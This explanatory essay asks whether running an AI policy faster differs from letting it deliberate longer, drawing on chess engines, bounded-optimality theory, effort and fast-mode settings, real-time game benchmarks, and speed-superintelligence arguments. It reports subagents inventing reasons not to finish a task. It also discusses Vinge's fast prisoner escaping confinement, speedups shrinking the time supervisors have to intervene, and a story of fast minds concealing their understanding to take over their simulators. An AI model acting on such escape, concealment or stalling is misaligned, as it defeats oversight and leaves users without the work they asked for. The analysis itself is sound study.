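# Running the same AI policy faster versus letting it think longer before each decision

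## Three ways to spend more computing power on the same program

A chess program chooses a move by playing out possible continuations from the current position, scoring the positions they lead to, and picking the move with the best prospects. A stopping rule determines when this search ends. One common rule is a fixed depth, such as six moves ahead, counting each side's move as one. On a computer twice as fast, a program with this rule plays the same moves in half the time. Another common rule is a fixed time, such as one minute per move. On the faster computer, the program then searches about twice as many positions in its minute, looks further ahead, and sometimes plays a different move. The code and hardware are the same in both cases, so the stopping rule alone determines whether the added computing power produces the same game sooner or a different game.

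"The same system, a thousand times faster" can mean a system that makes its usual decisions a thousand times as quickly, or one that puts a thousand times as much computation into each decision. Disputes about fast AI systems often depend on which meaning is intended, because an argument that holds for one may fail for the other.

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, shows both effects within a few milliseconds. Its developers' manual, *UCI & Commands*, prints two searches from the starting position. Both examined the same number of positions at every depth from one to twelve, but one ran faster. At depth six, each had examined 1,303 positions and chose to open with the king's pawn, but the slower search took 16 milliseconds to get there and the faster one took 6. If both had been stopped at 10 milliseconds, the slower search would have chosen the queen's pawn, because it had completed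 only depth four, while the faster one would have chosen the king's pawn. Longer searches make chess programs stronger on average, but a single extra step can also change the chosen move without necessarily improving it. Both searches switched to the queen's pawn at depth seven, to a knight move at depth eight, and back to the king's pawn at depth ten.

Stockfish has a testing option that counts positions instead of seconds. With the option set to 600, a game of 300 seconds plus a 3-second increment becomes a fixed allowance of 181.8 million positions, however long the machine takes to search them. A faster computer finishes earlier but has no other advantage.

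### Policy, program and machine

A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it has observed and remembered. The *program* is the code that carries out the policy, and the *machine* is the hardware that runs the code at some speed. The depth-six chess player has the same policy on every machine. The one-minute player examines as many positions as its hardware can manage in a minute and then plays the best move found, so better hardware gives it a different policy even though its code stays the same.

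The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian put this dependence into a formula. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), describe a system's outward behaviour as an agent function *f*, which assigns an action to every history of observations up to a given moment. A program *l* and a machine *M* jointly determine it:

*f* = Agent(*l*, *M*)

Since *M* appears on the right-hand side, one program can behave differently on different machines. The agent function is a stricter notion than a policy because it also covers the time when the program is still computing and its output may be a null action. A depth-six player that answers after 6 milliseconds has the same policy as one that answers after 16, but a different agent function, because it acts sooner. This difference doesn't matter in casual play, but it matters a great deal under tournament rules.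 Russell and Subramanian point out that a program which searches every line to the end for the perfect move keeps searching even after its flag falls, the signal that it has lost on time.

Extra computing power can let an unchanged program run faster, run as more copies, or deliberate more before each decision. With a *speedup*, the program performs the same steps in less time, like the depth-six player on the faster computer. *Copies* are several instances of one policy running at the same time. A hundred depth-six players can play a hundred games at once, but each plays no better than it would alone. *Deliberation per decision* is the computation a system does between an observation and the action it takes in response. In the searches above, raising Stockfish's depth from six to twelve changed its policy without changing its code, and increased the number of positions it examined from 1,303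 to 41,207.

### Fast mode and effort

AI companies now sell speed and deliberation as separate settings. Anthropic's language model Claude, like its competitors, produces text one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Some tokens form the answer, and others form what the companies call thinking, which is reasoning the model generates before it answers or acts.

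A customer can switch on "fast mode", which Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes as the same model in a faster configuration, with up to 2.5 times the output tokens per second and "no change to intelligence or capabilities". The gain is mainly in output speed, not in the wait for the first token. In November 2026, Anthropic offered fast mode on Claude Opus 5.5 and the more capable Claude Fable 5.2, and recommended it for live debugging and tight deadlines, where speed matters more than the price of tokens. A million output tokens from Opus 5.5 cost $20 at standard speed, $40 in fast mode, and $10 in batch processing, for customers who can leave their requests in a queue.

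The other setting, "effort", has five levels, from low to max, and changes how many tokens the model spends on a request. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it a behavioural signal, not a strict budget. At a low level the model still thinks about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at a higher one. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, higher effort also leads the model to read more files, verify more, and go further through a task before it checks in with the user. Effort is the closest thing a language model has to a depth setting, though it isn't strictly deliberation, because some of the extra work, such as running a test, is an action that brings back new information.

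Fast mode raises the price of each token without changing how many tokens the model produces. The effort setting changes the number of tokens at the same price per token, and this affects the waiting time, the bill and the quality of the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, at all five effort levels on its Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks. Output rose elevenfold, from 13.1 million tokens at low effort to 143.7 million at max, and the score rose from 58 to 66. The step from the second-highest level ("xhigh") to max was poor value, raising the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76 and the score from 65 to 66.

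A customer can also use extra speed to let a model think longer. Dubach (2026), in *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, used Artificial Analysis data to calculate how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol takes to complete the whole set of tests at different effort levels. It took about 88 hours and scored 57 at high effort, and took 150 hours and scored 59 at xhigh. OpenAI says its *Fast mode* runs this model at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, for twice the price. If the model ran at that full speed throughout, the xhigh run would take 60 hours, less than the high-effort run takes at standard speed. The customer would get the better score sooner, for roughly three times the money. This is similar to the example of the one-minute chess player, except that the chess program automatically uses extra speed to search more, while a language model in fast mode thinks no longer than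 before unless somebody raises the effort level.

Companies also sell products that run multiple copies of a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a model that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, separate model instances that each take part of a job. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has an Ultra setting that splits one task among several subagents, whereas its max effort setting makes a single instance reason for longer. Dubach tried Ultra on large jobs and found that the agents sometimes expanded the plan, checked one another's work and came up with new reasons not to finish.

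### When a fast model is a different model

In February 2026 OpenAI released Spark, a coding model that generates more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, tuned to make minimal edits and to run tests only when the user asks for them. Spark is therefore a different policy, not an extreme case of fast mode. A developer who finds more mistakes in Spark's code than in GPT-5.3-Codex's can't attribute them to speed, because the smaller model and the missing tests could each account for them.

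A cleaner comparison became possible in August. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced the full GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times its standard speed, or 750 tokens per second, and acknowledged that real-time speed had until then usually required a smaller or more specialised model. Cerebras, which supplies the chips for this service too, ran the same model at both speeds on a benchmark of professional work tasks. Its report, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), found no loss of quality and a 5.6-fold overall gain in speed. Cerebras has a commercial interest in the quality result, but one would expect an unchanged model to perform equally well. The overall gain can fall well short of 14-fold because part of any task consists of running tools and sending data over networks, which faster token generation does not speed up. If generation ran a full 14 times faster in this test,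 those other activities would need to have taken only about 12 percent of the original time to limit the overall gain to 5.6-fold.

### Three meanings of risk

Whether a speedup makes a system more dangerous depends on what "dangerous" means, and people use "risk" for at least three quantities.

One kind of risk depends on what a single decision can achieve. Suppose a model is searching a bank's software for a way in. With a given amount of reasoning, it either finds the flaw or misses it, and running it faster only produces the same result sooner. Letting it reason longer might reveal a flaw it would otherwise miss. This risk depends on the policy, so it rises with deliberation whenever deliberation makes the decisions better.

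Running the same policy faster can increase the harm it does per hour without making any single action more harmful. If one fraudulent message in a thousand succeeds, a system that sends ten times as many messages an hour will defraud ten times as many people, as long as there are enough people left to contact. Ten copies running at ordinary speed would do the same damage. OpenAI provides a harmless example of faster work. Its researchers used to start a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and the company now expects several such rounds within a working day.

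Running a system faster can also reduce the time people have to step in. OpenAI's figures for Ultrafast imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. At that speed, a plan of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, takes 37 seconds to appear. In Ultrafast mode it takes less than three. Hardly anyone can read 1,500 words even in 37 seconds, so a supervisor who wants to object before the system acts on the plan needs it to wait at either speed. If it waits, the speedup doesn't reduce the supervisor's time to review the plan. If it doesn't, the faster system can finish making a mistake before anyone notices, when at standard speed someone might have caught it halfway through.

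This kind of risk depends on more than tokens per second. Spark is the fastest model mentioned so far, but OpenAI built it for users who interrupt and redirect it as it works. Claude at a high effort level is slower but does more before it checks in, so its user has fewer natural chances to object. Running many copies adds a separate difficulty, because one person supervising a thousand instances at ordinary speed can give each only a thousandth of their attention.

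It is unclear whether speed alone, with the policy held fixed, raises any of the three. One view is that enough speed is a superhuman power in itself, even for a mind that thinks no better than a human one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this possibility speed superintelligence. Another view is that a limited policy stays limited at any speed and only reaches its wrong answers sooner. Other writers agree that speed doesn't make a system smarter but still consider it dangerous, because a fast system can do too much before people can respond.

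## When a faster machine changes what a program decides

A depth-six chess player chooses the same moves on any computer, while a one-minute player usually chooses better moves on a faster one. Russell and Subramanian offer a way to put a number on what each program gains. Their formula *f* = Agent(*l*, *M*) gives the behaviour that a program *l* produces on a machine *M*. To score this behaviour, they place the agent in an environment *E*, follow the sequence of states that its actions bring about, and rate that sequence with a utility function *U*. The value of the program is then

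V(*l*, *M*, *E*) = *U*(effects(Agent(*l*, *M*), *E*))

where "effects" stands for the sequence of states. If the program might meet several environments, V is the average over them, weighted by how likely each one is.

This formula includes the machine, so the best program for a task depends on the hardware. Russell and Subramanian call a program *bounded-optimal* if no other program for the same machine has a higher value in the same environments. The older ideal of perfect rationality requires the best possible action at every moment, regardless of how long it takes to work out. No computer could meet that standard in tournament chess. But every computer has a bounded-optimal chess program, because its memory can hold only a finite number of programs and at least one of them must have the best expected results. This argument doesn't provide a way to find that program.

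### Deadlines and the cost of waiting

In a *turn-based setting*, the world doesn't change until the system acts. A fixed procedure therefore gets the same reward on every machine, and a faster machine can help only if the program uses the speed to compute more. In a *real-time setting*, the world keeps changing while the system computes, so the value of an action depends on when the system takes it.

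Russell and Subramanian study time pressure with simple programs, which run one or more decision rules. Each rule takes a certain time and recommends an action of a certain expected quality. Their main application is a mail sorter that must read the postcode on one letter before the next letter arrives. Their smallest example has three rules, which take two, five and seven seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively.

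With a fixed deadline, an answer is worth the same at any time before the deadline and nothing after it. The best program therefore runs only the best rule that finishes in time. If the deadline is six seconds, it runs the five-second rule. On a machine twice as fast, the seven-second rule finishes in 3.5 seconds and becomes the better choice.

With a fixed time cost, every second of computation costs the same amount, as when a taxi is waiting outside. The best program runs the rule whose quality minus time cost is highest. If a second costs 0.15, none of the three rules is worth running, because each yields only 0.1 in quality per second. At double speed, all three are worth running, and the seven-second rule is best, with a net value of 0.7 − 0.525 = 0.175.

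Sometimes the deadline is uncertain. The program has only the probability that the deadline will fall at each moment, but it receives a signal when the deadline comes and can then return its best answer so far. In this case, running several rules in a row, starting with the quickest, can work better than running just one. Such a sequence is a simple *anytime algorithm*, which can be stopped at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs. In a simulation of the mail sorter, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network at the most productive rate of arrival, with no extra computing power.

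### Three rules on a faster machine

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and the program runs all three rules in order. The two-second rule finishes at 2 seconds and the five-second rule at 7. The seven-second rule would finish at 14, which is always too late. The deadline has a 20 percent chance of falling before any answer is ready, a 50 percent chance of falling when the program has an answer worth 0.2, and a 30 percent chance of falling when it has one worth 0.5. The expected value is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

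Russell and Subramanian don't extend the calculation to faster machines, but the same method applies. A machine twice as fast has the answers ready at 1, 3.5 and 7 seconds, which raises the value to 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.435. The table also covers a machine four times as fast, one with unlimited speed, and two programs that each run only one rule.

| Program | Normal speed | Double speed | Four times the speed | Limit |
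|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second rule alone | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| Seven-second rule alone | 0.21 | 0.455 | 0.5775 | 0.7 |
| All three in sequence | 0.25 | 0.435 | 0.5675 | 0.7 |

The two-second rule gains a little from speed because it misses the deadline less often, but no machine can raise it above 0.2, the quality of its fixed response. The sequence also benefits from more deliberation. On the faster machines it completes the seven-second rule, which it never reached before, so the same code now implements a different policy and sometimes gives a better answer.

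A fixed policy can still gain a great deal from a faster machine. The seven-second rule gives only one answer, but doubling the speed more than doubles its value because that answer was good and usually came too late. A speedup helps a policy a lot if its decisions are good but late, and little if they are already prompt. Speed also changes how the policies rank. At normal speed the sequence beats the seven-second rule alone, but at double speed the seven-second rule does better because the sequence wastes time on the two quick rules.

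### What more speed cannot repair

Strict bounded optimality is a hard standard, since a small change in the hardware can make another program the best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser one, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which forgives a program for being slow by a constant factor. They write *kM* for a version of machine *M* that is *k* times faster. In the average-case version of the definition, a program *l* qualifies if there is some *k* such that, for every rival program *l′*,

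V(*l*, *kM*, *E*) ≥ V(*l′*, *M*, *E*)

The program gets the faster machine and its rivals keep the old one. A worst-case version of the test compares the programs' lowest values among environments of equal complexity, and requires the program to at least match its rivals only above some level of complexity. A program that passes is, in the paper's words, "basically along the right lines" and just needs better hardware, though Russell and Subramanian would not be happy with an enormous speedup factor *k*.

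This test separates programs that are too slow from programs that are not good enough. No program built from the three rules scores more than 0.25 on the original machine. The seven-second rule alone passes because it reaches 0.25 on a machine about 9 percent faster. The two-second rule alone fails for every *k* because it can never score above 0.2.

Ordinary complexity theory also ignores constant factors, but it usually does so by letting an algorithm run *k* times longer. A footnote in the paper explains that more time is equivalent to a faster machine for a conventional algorithm, which runs until it has the answer. But the programs in question set their own running time, trading time against quality, so allowing them more time may change nothing. A chess program that searches to depth six still stops at depth six if it is given an extra hour. Russell and Subramanian say one could instead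 slow down the whole environment by a factor of *k*, but they consider this a less realistic version of the same idea.

Extra speed can also make up for not knowing the deadline. Russell and Subramanian construct a universal program that runs the best procedure for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. Whenever the deadline comes, this program on a machine four times as fast does at least as well as a program designed for that deadline does on the original machine. The factor is four because the first run that is long enough may take almost twice the time needed, and the shorter runs before it together take almost as long again.

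### Speeding up the agent, the world or both

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter considers the same question from the side of the environment. He asks whether unlimited growth in computing speed would mean unlimited growth in intelligence, and answers that it depends on what speeds up.

If the agent and its environment both run twice as fast, they interact exactly as before, and only an outside clock would reveal the change. Hutter imagines a virtual world inhabited by software people. If someone speeds up that whole world, the only change its inhabitants notice is that everything outside seems to slow down.

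If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each action it takes. Its decisions are better informed but less carefully reasoned, and it can digest only so much information. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, though less new information arrives per unit of its own time. Hutter expects better decisions in this case, though perhaps only up to a point, because the agent has limited information to think about.

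That expectation holds only for an agent that uses the time it gains to think. Hutter agrees that more computing power leads to better decisions only if the algorithm "puts it to good use", as anytime algorithms do. He also asks whether the faster of two algorithms that give the same outputs for the same inputs is more intelligent, and concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Russell and Subramanian's value V avoids this difficulty because it measures only what the agent brings about. The faster algorithm has a higher V when acting sooner improves the outcome, and the same V otherwise.

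Hutter treats speeding up the agent as equivalent to slowing down the environment. This is convenient for experimenters, who can change the pace of a game much more easily than the speed of a language model.

### Language models in games that don't wait

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games in which a model crosses a road, steers a snake towards food, or cooks with a partner. The games advance by one step each time the model has had time to generate a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. Raising that number from 4,000 to 32,000 is equivalent to running the model on a machine eight times as fast. If the model has no action ready, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

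The experiment compares a reactive agent with a planning agent. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek's V3 model, which answers without extended reasoning, and always responds within 4,000 tokens. The planning agent uses DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which reasons with no limit on length and then produces a plan of several moves. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the three games at medium difficulty.

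| Agent | 4,000 tokens per step | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive (V3) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| R1, cut off at 4,000 tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Planning (R1) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

An eightfold speedup doesn't help the reactive agent, which makes one move per step in any case and doesn't use the extra time. The same speedup takes the planning agent from nearly useless to nearly perfect. At the game's fastest pace, its plans are often sensible but out of date, because the snake keeps moving while the agent reasons and then follows an old plan into a wall.

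V3 and R1 are different models, so the gap between their scores isn't due only to thinking time. But the same pattern appeared when Wen and colleagues ran a single later model, DeepSeek-V3.2, at the hardest difficulty with its thinking mode on and off. Its average score was 0.42 at every pace with thinking off, but rose from almost zero to 0.81 across the same paces with thinking on.

The truncated R1 agent's scores show why the term "anytime algorithm" can mislead when applied to language models. A chess program that searches one depth at a time always has a best move so far, but a language model interrupted mid-reasoning may have no usable answer. In these games, the interruption usually meant that the agent did nothing. Wen and colleagues got better results by running both models side by side, with the reactive one reading R1's unfinished reasoning before each move. This combination scored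 0.58 at the fastest pace and 0.89 at the slowest.

The games in this experiment moved very slowly by human standards. When Wen and colleagues repeated it with a real clock, DeepSeek's service produced about 21 tokens per second, and the games advanced once every six minutes. Even at that pace, the planning agent scored 0.12 in the road game, 0.04 in the snake game and 0 in the kitchen game.

### Wrong answers and late answers

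A fast system and a slow one can have similar scores for opposite reasons. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) separates the reasons by keeping a model's answers fixed and changing only the pace of events. The test has eight simulated streams of events from four kinds of work. In one, a call centre must pause its recording while a customer reads out card details. The software applies the model's latest answer until a newer one arrives, and the score is the share of time that the answer in force is correct. Lin and Wang recorded each answer and its delay once, with a new event every two seconds, then recalculated the scores for intervals between events from half a second to eight seconds.

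OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at low effort, was right 99.9 percent of the time, ignoring delay. But it typically took 2.35 seconds, and averaged over the different paces, its correct decisions were in force only 49.5 percent of the time. Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text, took 0.23 seconds. It was right only 62.4 percent of the time, ignoring delay, but its correct decisions were in force 58.5 percent of the time.

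With no delay, the score in this test equals the untimed accuracy, so an infinitely fast machine would raise Astra from 49.5 to 99.9 percent and Jev from 58.5 to 62.4 percent. Astra resembles the seven-second rule, and Jev resembles the two-second rule. Part of each gain already appears at the slowest pace in the test, eight seconds between events, where Astra scored 87.5 percent and Jev 61.6 percent.

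Lin and Wang also tested models without reasoning to save time. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 0.77 seconds sooner. Its untimed accuracy fell from 95.8 to 81.9 percent, but the share of time with a correct decision in force rose from 52.1 to 55.5 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 1.13 seconds sooner, but its untimed accuracy fell from 89.9 to 43.5 percent, and the share of time with a correct decision in force fell from 45.5 to 30.9 percent.

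The events in these streams follow a script, so a bad decision never makes the next one harder, as it does in a game. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on six kinds of video game, which either paused during each response or kept running. Sol did better in five of the six when the games paused, but when they kept running it averaged 1.51 out of 100, against 13.51 for Jev. Sol took about 19 seconds per response. In one Snake task the snake moves every 667 milliseconds, so a response that slow would arrive about 28 moves late.

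Quick responses were not enough for a good score. Pan and colleagues tested ten decision models like Jev, all of which answered in under a second. The quickest, at a quarter of a second, scored 7.42, while the best score, 16.62, went to a model that took 0.82 seconds. Jev benefited most from deliberation between games, when Sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. The instructions changed Jev's policy, and after two rounds its average score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19 without any additional thinking during play.

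In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) classified the failures of a small model, Qwen3-4B, in games including Frogger, where a frog must cross a busy road. They first trained it in a version of the game that waits for each move. On an unfamiliar task, this agent lost every game when the traffic moved after every 50 tokens of thought, but won 49.2 percent when the traffic moved after every 400, which is equivalent to running the same policy eight times faster. It made no wrong moves in the games it lost. Each time, a car hit the frog while the agent was still thinking.

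Training under time pressure worked better than running the model faster. Schneider and colleagues gave the model new observations while it was reasoning and gradually sped up the game during training. The agents won 94.6 percent of games at the slow pace and 69.3 percent at the fast one. They had learned when to stop thinking, a change of policy that a faster machine would not have produced. A simpler method, which forces the model to act when it reaches a token limit, eliminated late moves but led to wrong ones, and agents using it won only 24.2 percent of games at the fast pace.

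### Speed in a contest

Acting first is valuable in itself when a program faces opponents. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in the fighting game *Street Fighter* and in a simulated stock exchange that gives better prices to faster traders. They got faster decisions by storing a model's numbers less precisely, which changes its answers somewhat, or by using a smaller model, which changes them a lot.

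The comparison closest to a pure speedup is between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same three-billion-parameter model. Switching to 8-bit numbers usually makes little difference to a model's answers, but it cut the response time from 349 to 222 milliseconds, and the faster version won 72.5 percent of its matches. The game accepts only about five actions per second, so responses faster than 200 milliseconds bring no further gain. A model half the size answered in 142 milliseconds but did badly because its decisions were worse.

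On the exchange, speed increased a profitable model's gains and an unprofitable model's losses. A model with 14 billion parameters earned 17.2 percent in a day at 16-bit precision and 23.1 percent at 8-bit, as its response time fell from 1,302 to 801 milliseconds. A model with seven billion parameters lost 3.3 percent at 16-bit precision and 12.9 percent at 8-bit, where it was also faster. Kang and colleagues conclude that faster responses can increase the rate of loss when the decisions are poor. The evidence is weak because it comes from two stocks on one day in August 2024. Another version of the seven-billion-parameter model was slightly faster still and lost only 7.3 percent, so precision or chance must explain part of the difference.

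Better judgment can outweigh a large delay. In a two-player game in *OmniGameArena* (2026), GPT-5.5 took about 16 seconds per decision while its rivals took four to seven, yet it had the highest average win rate when playing first, at 60 percent. A narrow policy can also beat much more general ones if it is quick. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) describes a tiny model built only for that shooting game. It responded in 29 milliseconds, and it survived longer and scored more kills than language models thousands of times its size. Its speed and specialised training both contributed to this result.

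A model's rank can depend as much on the hardware that serves it as on its reasoning. In *Beyond Scaling* (2026), several reasoning models that did well in turn-based contests dropped sharply in real time. GLM-4.6, a strong reasoner that ran on highly optimised infrastructure, finished near the top. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, part of its success was due to the machine *M* rather than the program *l*.

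The value of a speedup also depends on how fast the other agents are. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put four agents into a shooting game that continues while they think. When the agents had to cooperate, playing in real time lowered the scores of all five models tested. When they competed, it could hurt the stronger models more than the weaker ones. A central controller and more elaborate planning methods could improve coordination, but the time they took could cancel the benefit.

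## The case that speed alone can produce superhuman power

The speedups measured so far are modest, at eightfold in the games that Wen and colleagues slowed down and at most fourteenfold in OpenAI's Ultrafast mode. Writers who regard speed as a superhuman power in itself have in mind much larger speedups, from ten thousandfold to a millionfold and beyond. They also assume a far more capable policy, one that can do whatever a human mind can do.

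### A prisoner with years to think

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives an early version of the argument. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, was replying to Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine machines of greater than human intelligence and still use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine a prisoner confined at home, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out over a period of years in the prisoner's own time.

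At this ratio, a year of thought takes 32 seconds of the masters' time, so a plan that needs five years of work is ready in under three minutes. If a master takes ten seconds to answer a question, the prisoner has almost four months to prepare the next one. The prisoner doesn't have to be cleverer than the masters. Vinge calls this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity". He reserves "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ from ours by more than speed, and doubts that even a thousand years of sped-up thinking would give a dog any human insight.

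The argument works best if escape requires only planning. The data link doesn't speed up with the prisoner, so the prisoner receives the same number of facts per calendar day but only a millionth as many per year of thought. A prisoner who lacks some fact about the lock may have to wait for it. Hutter raises this problem for any agent that speeds up while its environment doesn't.

Vinge also doubts that a weakly superhuman mind would last. He expects it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million-fold speedup is tens of thousands of years of thought. In the essay's later discussion of immortality, he puts the limit much lower, saying that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. At the same speedup, three thousand years would pass in about 26 hours. Neither limit helps the masters much if the escape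 plan takes three minutes, but both count against the idea that speed gives a mind unlimited power.

In the essay, Vinge also compares thinking with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals, whereas people can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge infers that machines that do this even faster would be as far beyond us as we are beyond the lower animals. The comparison only partly supports the value of speed, because human thought also solves problems in a different way from natural selection, and much of the gain may come from that difference.

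### A thesis in an afternoon

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom's estimate that an emulation running ten thousand times as fast as a biological brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right, since four hours at the lower speed amount to more than four and a half years of uninterrupted work, and eight hours at the higher speed amount to about nine hundred years.

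To such a mind, the outside world would seem to move extremely slowly. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which seems to take several hours to reach the carpet. In that time, the fast mind orders a replacement, reads a couple of scientific papers and takes a nap. Several hours is a slight overestimate, since a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which would feel like about 75 minutes at ten thousand times human speed. People would seem slow too, though Hutter observes that they wouldn't seem any less intelligent.

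Bostrom therefore expects a fast mind to prefer digital work. It could live in virtual reality, earn a living in the information economy, and deal mainly with other fast minds. For physical work, it might use microscopic tools, because small limbs can move faster than large ones. Light travels about a million times as fast as a jet plane, so to a mind sped up a million-fold, a message to the other side of the world would seem to take as long as the flight does now. To reduce such delays, fast minds that needed to talk often might move into computers in the same building.

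Speed would give an enormous advantage in writing, programming and mathematics, and a much smaller one in anything that involves moving heavy objects. But this is an extrapolation, and Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has experience of human-level minds running at very different speeds. His figure of a thousand years also assumes that one mind can remain productive for that long, when no scholar has ever worked for even a hundred. If Vinge is right about the tape loop, the later centuries would be worth much less than the first.

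### From a faster mind to a better one

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that speed gives no lasting advantage, because an ordinary human mind could do everything a fast one does if it had more time, and that some problems may need a better kind of mind. Bostrom calls such a mind a quality superintelligence, and compares its advantage over us to our advantage over other animals. He also describes a collective form, made up of many smaller minds.

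He replies to the sceptic that each form could eventually produce the others. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, distinguishes a system's "direct reach", the tasks it can do itself, from its "indirect reach", which also includes what it could do by first building something else. The three forms have different direct reaches but the same indirect reach. A fast emulation might never be able to solve a certain problem itself, but it could do centuries of research on how minds work, design a better mind, and have that mind solve the problem.

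The philosopher David Chalmers describes much the same route in *The Singularity* (2010). He assumes that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence, and he points out that copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. But he thinks emulated brains on faster hardware, or in large clusters, might create a more intelligent machine much sooner than people could.

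This reply assumes that human-level research can produce a better mind and that the fast system can do that research. If the first assumption holds, ordinary humanity can also produce the better mind, given more time. Speed then changes when the better mind arrives, which could matter a great deal to everyone else if it takes a week instead of a century. If the second assumption is false, the reply fails. For example, a depth-six chess player running a million times faster will never design a better chess program, because all it does is choose chess moves.

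### Science from a few frames

In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, explores how much a fast thinker could learn from very little data. Stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, one every second, and people on Earth read the changes as a string of bits. The signal stops after a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits, and resumes ten years later. Each batch is one frame of a moving picture from a universe with different physics, whose inhabitants are running our universe as a simulation.

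Scientists spend the first ten years narrowing the possibilities to two main theories, and the first 128 bits of the second frame support one of them. The third frame forces a major revision of the equations, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Thousands of years later, people realise the aliens are trying to teach them the word for "rock". The humans hide how much they understand, study the aliens' psychology, and eventually gain the means to act in the aliens' world. Counting from the first conversation, this takes half a billion years on Earth and three days for the aliens, a speed ratio of about sixty billion.

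The story answers the worry that a sped-up mind would run short of information. Yudkowsky accepts that one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But at that limit, twenty bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million, and people come nowhere near this efficiency. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, and that our civilisation would too if it had ten years to study each frame.

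The story is weak evidence that speed alone can produce superhuman power, even setting aside that its author decided how it ends. The people in it needed new data as well as time to think, since a decade of analysis left them with two theories until a further frame favoured one. They also have advantages besides speed. Their average IQ is 140, one in a thousand is a potential Einstein, and they work as a whole civilisation that trains new scientists in every generation. According to the last line, the outcome came from their being smarter than the aliens as well as faster.

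### The speed explosion

The arguments so far take the speedup as given. Another argument tries to show that fast minds would make themselves faster without limit. Chalmers traces it to articles by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Yudkowsky in 1996. He distinguishes this "speed explosion" from the better-known intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor, and either could happen without the other.

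Suppose computer speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems as capable as human engineers take over the design work. After two years their speed doubles. The next doubling again takes them two years of work, but they now work twice as fast, so only one calendar year passes. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

The series has infinitely many doublings, and they all fit into four calendar years. Most of the increase comes at the end. After ten doublings, the designers are about a thousand times faster than at the start, with a day and a half left. After twenty, they are about a million times faster, with two minutes left.

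In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky writes the same idea as an equation. In suitable units, human engineers improve computer speed *s* exponentially with calendar time *t*, so that *s* = e^*t*. If the engineers run on their own chips, progress depends instead on *y*, the amount of time they have experienced, and their experienced time passes at the rate *s*:

d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

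This reaches infinity at a finite time *C*. In the equation, the engineers benefit from each improvement immediately, whereas in the series they wait until a doubling is complete. So with the same two-year doubling time, the equation gives a limit of about 2.9 years, compared with four for the series.

The conclusion depends on the premise that each doubling takes two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the designers experience them. The history of computing cannot confirm this, because every chip designer so far has thought at human speed, so subjective and calendar years have been the same.

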